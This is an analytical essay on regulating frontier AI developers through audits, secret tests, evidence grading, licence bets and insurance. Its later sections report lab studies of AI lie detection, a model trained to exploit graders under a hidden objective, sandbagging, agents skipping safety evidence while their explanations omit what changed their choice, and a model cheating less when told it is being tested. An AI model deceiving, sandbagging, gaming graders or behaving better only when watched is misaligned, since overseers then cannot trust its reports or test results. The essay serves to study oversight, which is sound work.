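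Keeping the tests secret can help if the developer overestimates what the regulator knows. Suppose ten tasks matter, the regulator has tests for four, and the developer knows of eight. If the regulator publishes its tests, the developer works on only those four tasks. If the regulator instead keeps them secret and draws one at random, a developer that thinks any of the eight might come up works on all eight. The two tasks that neither side knows about get no attention in either case.

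The bluff becomes less effective over time because each round reveals some of the tests. With 400 possible tasks, the paper's upper limit on the resulting loss reaches about 5 percent of its maximum after 20 rounds if the regulator reveals one task per round, and 50 percent if it reveals 20 per round. But a score based on one task is about four and a half times as noisy as a score based on 20. A regulator deciding on a single release needs an accurate score more than a company ranking models every week does, so it may have to accept revealing tasks faster.

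The lasting remedy is to keep adding missing tasks, using incident reports and reviews of what the tests leave out. The researchers simulated this using data on how 48 AI systems answered MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam. They sorted the questions by eight underlying skills and hid from the evaluator every question that needed any of four of them. When the evaluator never added any of the missing questions, the developer's training drifted further from what society needed. When it kept adding them, the drift peaked and then shrank. The developer's behaviour is simulated, although the exam data are real. The whole argument also depends on what developers believe about secret tests, which is hard to measure. Secret tests are also harder for the public to scrutinise.

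### How much an audit of a given size must miss

A developer might also pass the audit with one model and release another. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much this can achieve when the auditor sees a limited number of decisions. In their model, a company has a program that says yes or no to each person on a fixed list. After the audit, the company may switch to any program that gives the same answers for the people the auditor checked.

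The company can widen the difference between two groups' approval rates by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*, where *N* is the number of decisions it would like to change, *B* is the number the auditor checks and *s* is the size of the larger group. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each group and approves half of each. The most unfair program would change 1,000 decisions, approving everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Even if an auditor makes 100 checks and all of them fall on those decisions, the lender can still create a difference of 90 percentage points. Keeping the difference below 5 points would take more than 950 checks.

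An audit sample limits cheating even less when it must also measure fairness accurately. If the auditor must check equal numbers from both groups and estimate the difference between them to within 5 points, only about 52 of its 100 checks fall on decisions the company wants to change. The difference could then be as large as about 95 points.

These are worst cases, in which the company can build a program that gives any pattern of answers it likes. When Verma and colleagues tried simple statistical models and a small neural network on real datasets, much less manipulation was possible. The results cover yes-or-no decisions about a known list of people, whereas an AI model accepts endless possible inputs, so the exact formula does not carry over. The practical lesson probably still applies. The limit exists because the auditor cannot tell which program the company is using, so confirming that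 the released model is the tested one would rule out the switch and may be worth more than thousands of extra test questions.

### Who could have altered the record

A document's value as evidence depends on who could have changed it before the auditor saw it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence about AI agents by this criterion.

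| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account | The system, its operator or its provider |
| 1 | Logs kept by the provider | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a log that outsiders witness | The provider, by inventing a record before logging it |
| 3 | Records from hardware that proves which code ran | Somebody who breaks into the hardware or its proof system |

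A frontier developer is usually the provider and the operator at once, so ordinary company logs protect only against tampering by the model itself.

An auditor that the regulator appoints and pays has little reason to hide a problem, but the records it reads may still be false. If the developer has deleted an entry, even an honest auditor will confirm a false history. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit by the weakest of three things: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. A regulator-appointed auditor that uses the developer's own model to read self-reported logs gets the top grade for who controls the auditor, but zero overall.

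A reviewer that runs on the same model as the audited agent tends to miss the same faults. With the parameters Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, a reviewer from the same model family catches about 10 percent of the faults the audited agent missed, and one from a different vendor catches about 51 percent.

They also calculate what happens when a regulator-appointed auditor uses independent tools but has only the provider's logs. The auditor catches all the duplicate invoices with altered payment details and 86 percent of the cases in which a hidden instruction made the agent suppress a warning, but no rewritten logs and no secret coordination between AI systems. The zeros result from assuming that these last two faults leave no trace in ordinary logs, which seems too strict, since a careless forger may leave contradictions. None of the percentages comes from a real audit. Still, a developer that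 can choose how to cheat will choose a method that doesn't show up in the records, so an average detection rate overstates how well this kind of audit works.

A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a project that monitored 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because its tool might have read only part of the page. A digital signature on a partial reading would still be valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out. Stating the population and the omissions would also expose the shrunken sample in Burnat and Davidson's simulation.

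A developer's staff can supply evidence that the developer does not control, so Brundage and colleagues say many of their recommendations depend on or benefit from strong whistleblower protection.

### Ranking evidence requests

A regulator can combine results from several models into a workable procedure, though no single model ranks evidence requests by all three of relevance, cost and how hard the evidence is to fake.

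The procedure begins with the claims on which approval depends, leaving out requirements that no licence scheme could enforce. For each claim, the regulator estimates the probability that it is false and the loss from approving the model if it is, then multiplies the two to get the relevance of any evidence about that claim. Glazer and Rubinstein's result supports this step directly, as long as the developer cannot move its weaknesses around.

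Next, the regulator lists the ways a developer could produce a reassuring result without being safe: altering the record, choosing the sample, training for the test or switching AI models. It then estimates the detection rate when a developer tries these methods. The theoretical models justify estimating this rate, but its value has to come from experiments on how much access, data and computing power each add to detection.

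The score is relevance times this lower detection rate, minus the cost. The table uses invented figures for a regulator that would otherwise approve, and it leaves out false alarms.

| Request | Probability claim is false | Loss if false | Detection rate, honest developer | Detection rate, developer that fakes | Cost | Score, honest | Score, faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score the developer's own tests for a dangerous capability | 0.05 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.05 |
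| Run the auditor's own secret tests for it | 0.05 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Confirm that the released model is the tested one | 0.02 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Read the minutes of the release decision | 0.10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Re-scoring the developer's tests ranks first if the developer is honest and third if it is not. The top two requests in the ranking for an honest developer examine the same claim, so making both is worth less than the sum of their scores. The secret tests and the check on the released model are complements, because a test of a model that nobody will use proves little. The regulator should therefore compare bundles of requests as well as single requests, as Bui and Mai's work on AI reviewers suggests.

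If the regulator followed the ranking strictly, the developer could predict which requests it would not face and neglect whatever they would have covered. The regulator should set aside part of its budget for requests drawn at random from the whole list, and keep the draw secret until the developer has filed its report. Truong and colleagues' results and the simulation of repeated audits both favour unpredictability, but neither shows how much of the budget to set aside. After each audit or incident, the regulator should add the claims it had overlooked and rank the list again.

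## Models that replace inspection with money at stake

A regulator that cannot afford to inspect can instead ask developers to bet money that their models are safe. A developer usually knows more about its model than an auditor could learn in a few weeks. The regulator can therefore set the stakes so that only a developer that expects to pass a test will pay to take it.

### Licences as bets

Suppose a regulator charges an entry fee of 8, tests the model on one randomly chosen question, and grants a licence worth 10 if the model passes. A developer whose model passes a share *q* of the questions gains 10*q* − 8 on average, so it enters only if *q* is above 80 percent. Estimating a pass rate near 80 percent to within five points would take about 250 questions. The regulator can ask just one because the developer's willingness to pay the fee indicates that *q* is above 80 percent.

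The drawback is that luck plays a large part in who gets a licence. A developer that fails the test 15 percent of the time gains only 0.5 on average, so a cautious company might not take part.

In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Bates, Jordan and colleagues developed the idea for drug approval. In their example, a company knows whether its drug works but the regulator does not. A trial costs $10 million, and a useless drug passes 5 percent of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. When useless drugs outnumber good ones by 20 to 1 and good ones pass 80 percent of the time, 56 percent of approved drugs are useless. To deter companies from testing drugs they know are useless, the false pass rate must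 be no higher than the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval, which is 1 percent when approval is worth $1 billion.

Bates and colleagues also examined simplified versions of the US drug regulator's rules, in which trials cost $50 million in total. One rule requires two successful trials, which a placebo passes about once in 1,600 attempts. This rule deters bluffing when approval is worth $10 billion but not when it is worth $100 billion. Frontier AI developers may expect rewards on that larger scale, so a leading developer could still bluff on a test that would deter a small company.

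The licence's value can rise with the strength of the evidence, as long as a bad product earns no more than the fee on average. Dividing the licence's value by the fee gives an e-value, a statistical score that is never negative and averages at most 1 for a bad product. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator with no prior gets the best worst-case result only from contracts of this kind. Blocking everyone does equally well in the worst case, but these contracts also let good products in.

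An e-value can build up question by question. Suppose each pass multiplies the developer's stake by 1.2 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. At a pass rate of 80 percent, the developer breaks even on average, because 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. Twenty passes and five failures leave it with about 1 percent of its stake, while 24 passes and one failure multiply the stake by about 16.

A regulator that cannot impose fines can also charge an entry fee instead. In the main example, where a successful lie is worth 20, a fee of 17 deters lying if the regulator inspects about 19 percent of "safe" reports. With a refundable deposit of 17, it would have to inspect 68 percent, because an uncaught liar gets a deposit back but not a fee. But safe developers pay the fee too, and those that expect to gain less than 17 stay out.

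### Which requirements a bet can enforce

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, revised in July 2026, gives the exact condition under which bets of this kind can sort developers perfectly. Each developer has an evidence distribution *P*, which is the probability of each test result its model might produce. Let *N* be the set of evidence distributions that break the rules. The regulator charges a fee *C* and offers a menu of licences. A licence *π* is worth *π*(*Z*) when the test result is *Z*, up to a fixed cap above *C*. Perfect sorting requires two things:

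- For every *P* in *N*, every licence has an average value E<sub>*P*</sub>[*π*(*Z*)] ≤ *C*, so non-compliant developers stay out.
- For every *P* outside *N*, at least one licence has E<sub>*P*</sub>[*π*(*Z*)] > *C*, so compliant developers enter.

The main theorem is that such a menu exists if and only if *N* is closed and convex. "Closed" means roughly that borderline cases count as failures, as a pass rate of exactly 80 percent does in the simple example. "Convex" means that if *P* and *Q* are both in *N*, so is every mixture *λP* + (1 − *λ*)*Q*, with *λ* between 0 and 1.

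Convexity is necessary because a licence's average value for a mixture is the average of its values for the parts. If two failing models each earn at most 8 from every licence, a service that switches between them at random also earns at most 8. If the rules count that mixture as compliant, the regulator must either exclude it, which breaks the second condition, or offer a licence that is profitable for at least one of the failing models, which breaks the first. When *N* is closed and convex, a standard theorem of geometry guarantees that each compliant distribution has a score whose average is higher under that distribution than under any distribution in *N*. The regulator can rescale that score into a licence on which every failing developer at best breaks even.

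A checklist usually violates the condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 80 percent of dangerous requests in each of two categories, bioweapons and cyberattacks. Model A refuses 100 percent of the bioweapons requests and 70 percent of the cyberattack requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A service that sends each request to A or B with equal probability refuses 85 percent in each category and passes, though neither model has improved.

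The regulator can close this loophole by treating every mixture of failing models as a failure, which means replacing *N* with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. In the example, a developer then has to average more than 90 percent across the two subjects, so one that truly scores 85 percent on both stays out even though it meets both requirements. With ten such requirements, the average would have to exceed 98 percent. The researchers also suggest replacing the checklist with a weighted average, but a high score on cyberattacks does not make up for helping with bioweapons.

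The theorem is less discouraging in practice because it requires perfect sorting from one draw of evidence. A regulator that asked a thousand questions on each subject could reject A and B almost every time and still admit nearly all developers with an honest 85 percent pass rate. It would also admit a service that switched between A and B on every question, because that service would have the same pass rates as an honest developer. An auditor would have to look inside the system to distinguish them.

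The researchers ran three small experiments. In the first, a regulator that tested only against three forbidden patterns of evidence gave a profitable licence to a developer that mixed all three, while a regulator that tested against every mixture did not. The second used bird photographs in which water birds usually appear in front of water. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a model trained to cope with unusual backgrounds reached the cap, while an ordinary model that relied on the background did not earn back the fee. The regulator had based its definition of failure on another ordinary model, which made the task easier. In the third, the rules allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups' approval rates, but providers entered only when their gap was about 0.45 or less, because the test statistic overstated the gap. None of the experiments tested whether a real company would decline a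 licence that it should expect to lose money on.

### Menus of regulatory tracks

A regulator can also offer developers a choice of rules and learn from what they choose. In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (2026), the economist Roland Fryer argued that uniform rules fail because regulators cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour. Fryer reported working with companies that had dropped hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms chose more on merit than people did. The paper proposes that a developer either open its records to a certified auditor and face lighter duties, or keep them private and accept strict liability, meaning that it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was.

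Suppose releasing a model is worth 20 to a developer and an accident would do 1,000 in harm. The chance of an accident is 0.5 percent for the safer developer and 1.5 percent for the riskier one. On the open track, transparency costs 3, the developer has no liability, and the auditor stops a risky developer 80 percent of the time. On the private track, the developer pays for the harm from any accident.

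| Developer | Average gain, open track | Average gain, private track | Average gain, private track, if it can pay at most 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 17 | 15 | 19 |
| Riskier | 1 | 5 | 17 |

If developers can pay in full, the safer one chooses transparency and the riskier one chooses privacy, so the regulator can tell them apart. The regulator inspects only the developers that say they are safe. If neither can pay more than 200, both choose privacy and the regulator learns nothing. Even when the regulator can tell them apart, the riskier developer releases its model, which is tolerable only if money can make up for the harm.

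### Protection from lawsuits in return for oversight

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes rewarding developers that accept oversight. The government would license several private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that opted in would gain protection from tort lawsuits (claims for harm) over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing bodies could try different standards and methods. These bodies would oversee the whole company, since its models may change every week. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, makes a similar case in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, stressing that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standards would all be separate.

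AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, an arrangement also found in several US bills and a Connecticut pilot. The essay recommends mandatory insurance instead.

A second difficulty is that protection from lawsuits is worth most to the developers that expect to lose the most in them. Suppose applying for certification costs 3, and a safe developer expects to lose 5 in lawsuits while a risky one expects to lose 15. The safe developer gains 2 by applying. If the certifier catches 80 percent of risky developers, a risky one breaks even on average. If it catches 40 percent, the risky one gains 6 on average, three times as much as the safe one. A certified developer no longer has this money at stake, so this scheme depends more on good inspections than any other in this section, and the safeguards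 against a race to the bottom in Ball's proposal would have to be strong.

### Insurance in place of audits

With mandatory liability insurance, insurers lose money when developers cause harm, so they have a reason to check developers and charge risky ones more. Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that an insured company has less reason to be careful. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance can still reduce harm on balance when companies were already taking too little care, for example because they are racing for market share.

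Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, relies heavily on the example of nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants and uses the results to set premiums. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) adds that insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare risk with little data, but these insurers also inspected the plants.

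In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurance to have the same problems as cyber insurance. Cyber insurers had little data and relied on questionnaires that missed technical details. They set most premiums by a client's revenue or industry, so companies that improved their security often paid no less. Stricter checks were difficult because clients could move to a less intrusive insurer. Some insurers also found it cheaper to limit lawsuits than to prevent harm, and their lawyers kept the findings of investigations out of the record.

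Trout replies that cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously and require some basic protections. He adds that even a crude premium discourages risk if it rises with the scale of a company's activity. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that insurers still cannot see which models their clients run or whether clients have the controls they claim. I find the sceptics more convincing about ordinary policies, because nobody makes the insurer inspect closely. The nuclear example supports a much narrower scheme.

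Trout proposes such a scheme, in which only the few leading developers would have to buy cover for specified catastrophes, with a limit of at least $2 billion. They could not use pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects the market to fail at somewhat more than $500 million of cover, so developers would have to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), or the government would have to make insurers share the risk. The scheme also needs clear liability, because an insurer has little to price if nobody can sue the developer. Weil and Arnold (2025) likewise warn that insurance probably won't work without liability.

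### How the schemes cope with catastrophe

The largest harms would far exceed what any company or insurer could pay. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion for one company. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the US an estimated $16 trillion, 800 times that limit. If a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a loss that large, the expected harm would be $16 billion a year. An accurately priced $20 billion policy would cost about $20 million a year, before the insurer's expenses, so the premium would give the developer only a small fraction of the incentive it should have.

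Several proposals aim to put more money at stake. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make frontier developers jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot pay, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. Inspections would then fall to competitors, from whom developers most want to keep their secrets. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, where investors put up money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster occurs. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers and charge them fees based on expert surveys. The fees would not depend on what a developer could pay after a disaster, but they would be inaccurate if the experts' estimates were.

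Licence bets avoid this problem because the developer pays before release and no court has to collect anything afterwards. But they work only if the danger shows up in tests. Suppose a licence is worth 10 and the regulator wants to keep out a model that fails once in 1,000 trials, so it grants a licence only if the model passes every trial.

| Trials | Lowest fee that deters the failing model | Gain left for a model that never fails |
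|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.99 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.05 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 3.68 | 6.32 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 9.50 |

A higher fee can therefore replace most of the testing, but with few trials the fee is nearly as large as the licence's value. The regulator would also have to know that value quite accurately, because a developer with the failing model would enter if the regulator charged 9.05 for a licence worth 11. A fee does not help against a danger that the tests cannot reveal at all.

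The bets also assume that developers know how safe their models are. Suppose a developer believes there is a 70 percent chance that its model passes 95 percent of questions and a 30 percent chance that it passes only half. The developer expects the model to pass 81.5 percent of questions, so in the simple example it pays the fee of 8 and enters. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) allows for this uncertainty with a menu of contracts that differ in price, strictness and reward. A developer's choice of contract can reveal how confident it is, though confidence is a poor guide if the developer is sincerely wrong.

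Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar limit for taxes on harm, which fail to produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see their beliefs. In their model, the regulator does better by choosing between immediate release and a restricted trial. If it chooses a trial, it uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. An insurer with its own engineers could also correct an overconfident developer, but only by examining the AI system.

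Faked results are the most serious problem for licence bets. In the simple example, a developer that has seen the question in advance pays 8, passes, and gains 2 for certain, no matter how unsafe its model is. Raising the value of the licence makes cheating more attractive. Insurers can refuse to pay a client that lied to them, but then the victims may get nothing.

Putting money at stake can replace many inspections that would only give the regulator information developers already have, such as long test runs to measure a pass rate. The regulator still has to choose the test questions itself, keep them secret, and confirm that the released model is the one it tested. It also has to pay for research into dangers that developers have missed.

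## Laboratory experiments on what auditors can detect

The detection rate is an assumption in the models in the previous sections. In the main example it is 0.8, with a false alarm rate of 0.1. Researchers can measure such rates in the laboratory by planting a problem, so they know the right answer, and varying what an auditor may use to find it.

### Access, data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) jointly varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. The auditor is a detector, a small neural network trained on labelled examples to judge another model. They used its number of adjustable parameters as a proxy for computing power.

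The researchers trained a detector 64 times for each combination of resources and tested it on cases that were not in its training data. They drew curves through the combinations that scored equally well. If a curve connects a combination of much access and little data to one of little access and much data, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a program's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on artificial data, steering some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. The detector saw between 4 and 100 of a classifier's answers. Extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller detectors, and a larger detector cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference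 between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. A regulator checking a hiring program for discrimination should therefore ask for more queries before it seeks access to the program's internals.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. The researchers chose an input that was as similar as possible to the real one but made the classifier give the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

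They scored the detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen faked response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A detector that saw only the yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50 regardless of its size or how many queries it made, because a faked "yes" looks the same as an honest one unless the detector knows what the classifier would really have answered. Averaged over all budgets of data and computing power, the score rose by 0.08 when the detector also saw the classifier's raw numerical output, by 0.06 with the last internal layer, and by another 0.05 with the first layer, which is closest to the input. The middle layer added almost nothing. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and a larger detector rarely helped.

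Even full access gave an average of only about 0.69, though this includes detectors that had only one query per classifier to learn from. The faker in this experiment handed over real internals from the wrong input. A developer that invented internals to match the query might be harder to catch, although inventing several consistent layers is more work than flipping one answer.

The third task used four language models that anyone can download (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen), with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was told either to be truthful or to deceive when judging whether simple statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The detector received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

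With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal layers, the detector's average score was 0.90. Adding one internal layer raised it to 0.98, and with that layer and only 100 transcripts the score was 0.92. The detector that scored 0.90 had some grey-box access, because it also received a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its reply. It scored 0.86 from the text alone. The layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

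A detector's detection rate depends on its AUROC and on how suspicious a reply must be before the auditor raises an alarm. Suppose the detector's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts a false alarm rate of 0.1. Then AUROCs of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.98 give detection rates of about 0.70, 0.76 and 0.95. The test in the main example corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93.

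### The cheaper way to a given accuracy

Suppose a regulator wants a lie detector with an AUROC of at least 0.90. The table shows the smallest number of transcripts with which the largest detector reached that score in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. They tried seven amounts, from 100 to 3,000 transcripts.

| Audited model | Reply text only | Text and word probabilities | Text, probabilities and one internal layer |
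|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1,800 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Llama | Not reached | 1,800 | 100 |
| Mistral | Not reached | Not reached | 560 |
| Qwen | Not reached | Not reached | 100 |
| Average score of the four | Not reached | 3,000 | 100 |

Access to one internal layer replaces about 2,900 labelled transcripts on average. If each transcript costs $5, a price invented for illustration, secure access to the layer saves money when it costs less than $14,500. At $2 per transcript, the limit falls to $5,800.

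Relying on the average is risky because results differ by model. An auditor that buys transcripts instead of internal access will reach the target on Gemma and Llama but miss it on Mistral and Qwen, even with all 3,000 transcripts. Auditors may not know in advance which of these models a developer's new model resembles, so the internal layer is the safer purchase unless transcripts are very cheap. On Mistral, however, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities (0.88) did better than 100 transcripts with one layer (0.85).

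A stricter target changes what the auditor should buy. To average 0.98, the auditor needs either one layer and 3,000 transcripts or five layers and 560 transcripts. The four extra layers replace 2,440 transcripts, so at $5 per transcript they are worth up to $12,200.

Computing power is the least useful thing to buy for this task. A detector 25 times as large added at most 0.035, and a simple statistical model with no internal layers of its own did about as well. Extracting the internals of all four models took only 2.4 hours of graphics-processor time. The main difficulty of access is therefore likely to be protecting the developer's secrets. But "computing power" here means only the size of the detector, so the result is weak evidence about an auditor that needs computers to run long tests or retrain a model.

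The exchange rate may also understate the value of data. The transcripts came from only about 300 training statements per model, repeated under different instructions, and the auditor had seen every statement by 3,000 transcripts. Transcripts about new subjects might have improved the detector more.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

The high scores depend on the auditor having already seen the same kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the trained detectors on three other kinds: the model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, deliberately picked the wrong option on one, or misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

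Scores fell more on some kinds of lie than on others. Detectors scored about 0.8 on false self-descriptions, but on the deliberately wrong options they scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, slightly worse than chance. Those two detectors had scored higher, at 0.57 and 0.56, when they used word probabilities and no internal layers. When detectors could see internals, training on more transcripts of the original kind of lie also lowered their average score on new kinds by 0.015 to 0.028. Goyal and colleagues suggest that detectors with more information fit too closely to the lies they trained on.

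Under the same bell-curve assumption and with the best alarm threshold, the regulator's test in the main example would be worth about 8 if its AUROC were 0.99, but only about 1.9, less than its price of 3, if its AUROC were 0.67. An auditor that expects unfamiliar lies should probably spend any extra money on examples of different kinds of lies, since neither deeper access nor more of the same data reliably helps.

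### Searching for a hidden objective

In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, the auditors did not know what they were looking for, whereas the detectors above had a known target. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, but the team that could only query the model did not. Goyal and colleagues cite this difference as evidence that access matters.

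The game is closer to a real audit than a lie-detection score is, but only one team lacked deep access, and it might have failed through bad luck. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result cannot show whether a regulator should demand one or both.

Later work is less encouraging about deep access. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Those searching for it could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison by Avi Parrack and others in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its outputs.

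### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

Auditors also have to interpret what they see, and language models increasingly do part of that work. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested whether such a model detects when its evidence is irrelevant. A small Qwen model wrote audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. The passages and instructions stayed the same while the evidence changed. For some reports the model received notes on the text, for others it received readable summaries of another model's internal activity as it processed the passage, and for others it received both. In a control condition, the internal evidence came from a different passage.

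Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) | Citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 | 3.9 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 10.1 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 | – |

Even when the internal evidence came from the wrong passage, the reports averaged 9.7 citations. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report scored at least 4 on both measures, meaning it was mostly right about the policy but seriously misused the evidence. Only three of those 39 reports warned that their evidence was weak. The auditing model could work out the right conclusion from the passage and then add irrelevant citations, so a reader who checked only the conclusion would have missed the misused evidence.

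Both models in Yoo's experiment are small, and the passage contained the answer. In an audit of a model's hidden abilities, internal evidence may be the only evidence, which makes a wrong citation more harmful and harder to notice. A regulator could use the experiment's control condition as a routine check by occasionally adding evidence from another case to the file and seeing whether the auditor objects.

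More evidence can also make an AI reviewer miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of rule-breaking by a related model, GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also read GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference or said how many records the comparison covered. Persuasive reasoning may have made suspicious actions look innocent, or the two models may tend to overlook the same problems. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helped, so an auditor should measure the effect on its own AI reviewer before relying on that reviewer.

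### AI agents that choose whether to inspect

An AI agent may also decide which evidence to open. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models the choice between launching a product immediately and inspecting safety evidence first. Each model faced each of 900 scenarios five times. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150 and cancelling earned nothing. Inspecting the evidence deducted between 0 and 60 points, except in one condition where it might trigger a review and cancellation.

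When the scenario offered a named safety report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72 percent, GPT-5.5 68 percent and o3 48 percent. As the severity of the possible problem increased from negligible to high, o3's inspection rate rose from 15 to 89 percent and Sonnet's from 51 to 98 percent.

Cost mattered just as much. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when the evidence was free and brought no further duties. At a cost of 60 points, the rates fell to 72 percent for Opus, 33 percent for GPT-5.5, 32 percent for Sonnet and 18 percent for o3. (Tafveez chose some of these scenarios because the models had been reluctant to inspect in them, so typical rates would probably be higher.)

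The probability of a problem had much less influence, although it should strongly affect the value of information. If any problem would make the launch fail, inspecting saves 150 points whenever there is one. The evidence is then worth 15 points at a probability of 10 percent and 105 points at 70 percent, so an agent maximising its score would skip a 30-point inspection in the first case and inspect in the second. In the experiment, raising the probability from 10 to 70 percent increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Part of this weak response may be reasonable, because the average includes problems too mild to make a launch fail.

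The models' explanations were a poor guide to their choices. In borderline cases where a model had skipped diffuse background records, Tafveez reworded the offer as a search for a named report. This reversed 48 to 80 percent of the decisions, but only 20 to 68 percent of the new explanations mentioned the change. A regulator that uses AI agents should therefore log which evidence they open rather than rely on their stated reasons for leaving the rest.

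The models in the experiment were launching products, and an agent instructed to audit might look harder for evidence. Newer models have also overtaken all four. Still, a regulator can avoid the problem by making essential checks compulsory and keeping an agent's budget for evidence separate from its reward for finishing.

### Models that recognise a test

The audited model can also lower the detection rate without its developer's help. If it recognises a test and behaves better than usual, the auditor will see less misconduct than customers will.

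*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides the clearest measurement, from a task that tempted Anthropic's models to cheat. Telling the model, in one added sentence, that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated almost as often with the sentence (53 percent) as without it (57 percent). The results come from a couple of days' work, and the author calls them very tentative.

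Suppose an auditor runs such a task five times and raises an alarm if it sees any cheating. If the model cheats in 34 percent of runs, the auditor has an 87 percent chance of catching it, but at a cheating rate of 7 percent, that chance falls to 30 percent. If the detection rate in the main example fell by the same proportion, the regulator would have to inspect 55 percent of "safe" reports instead of 19 percent to deter lying.

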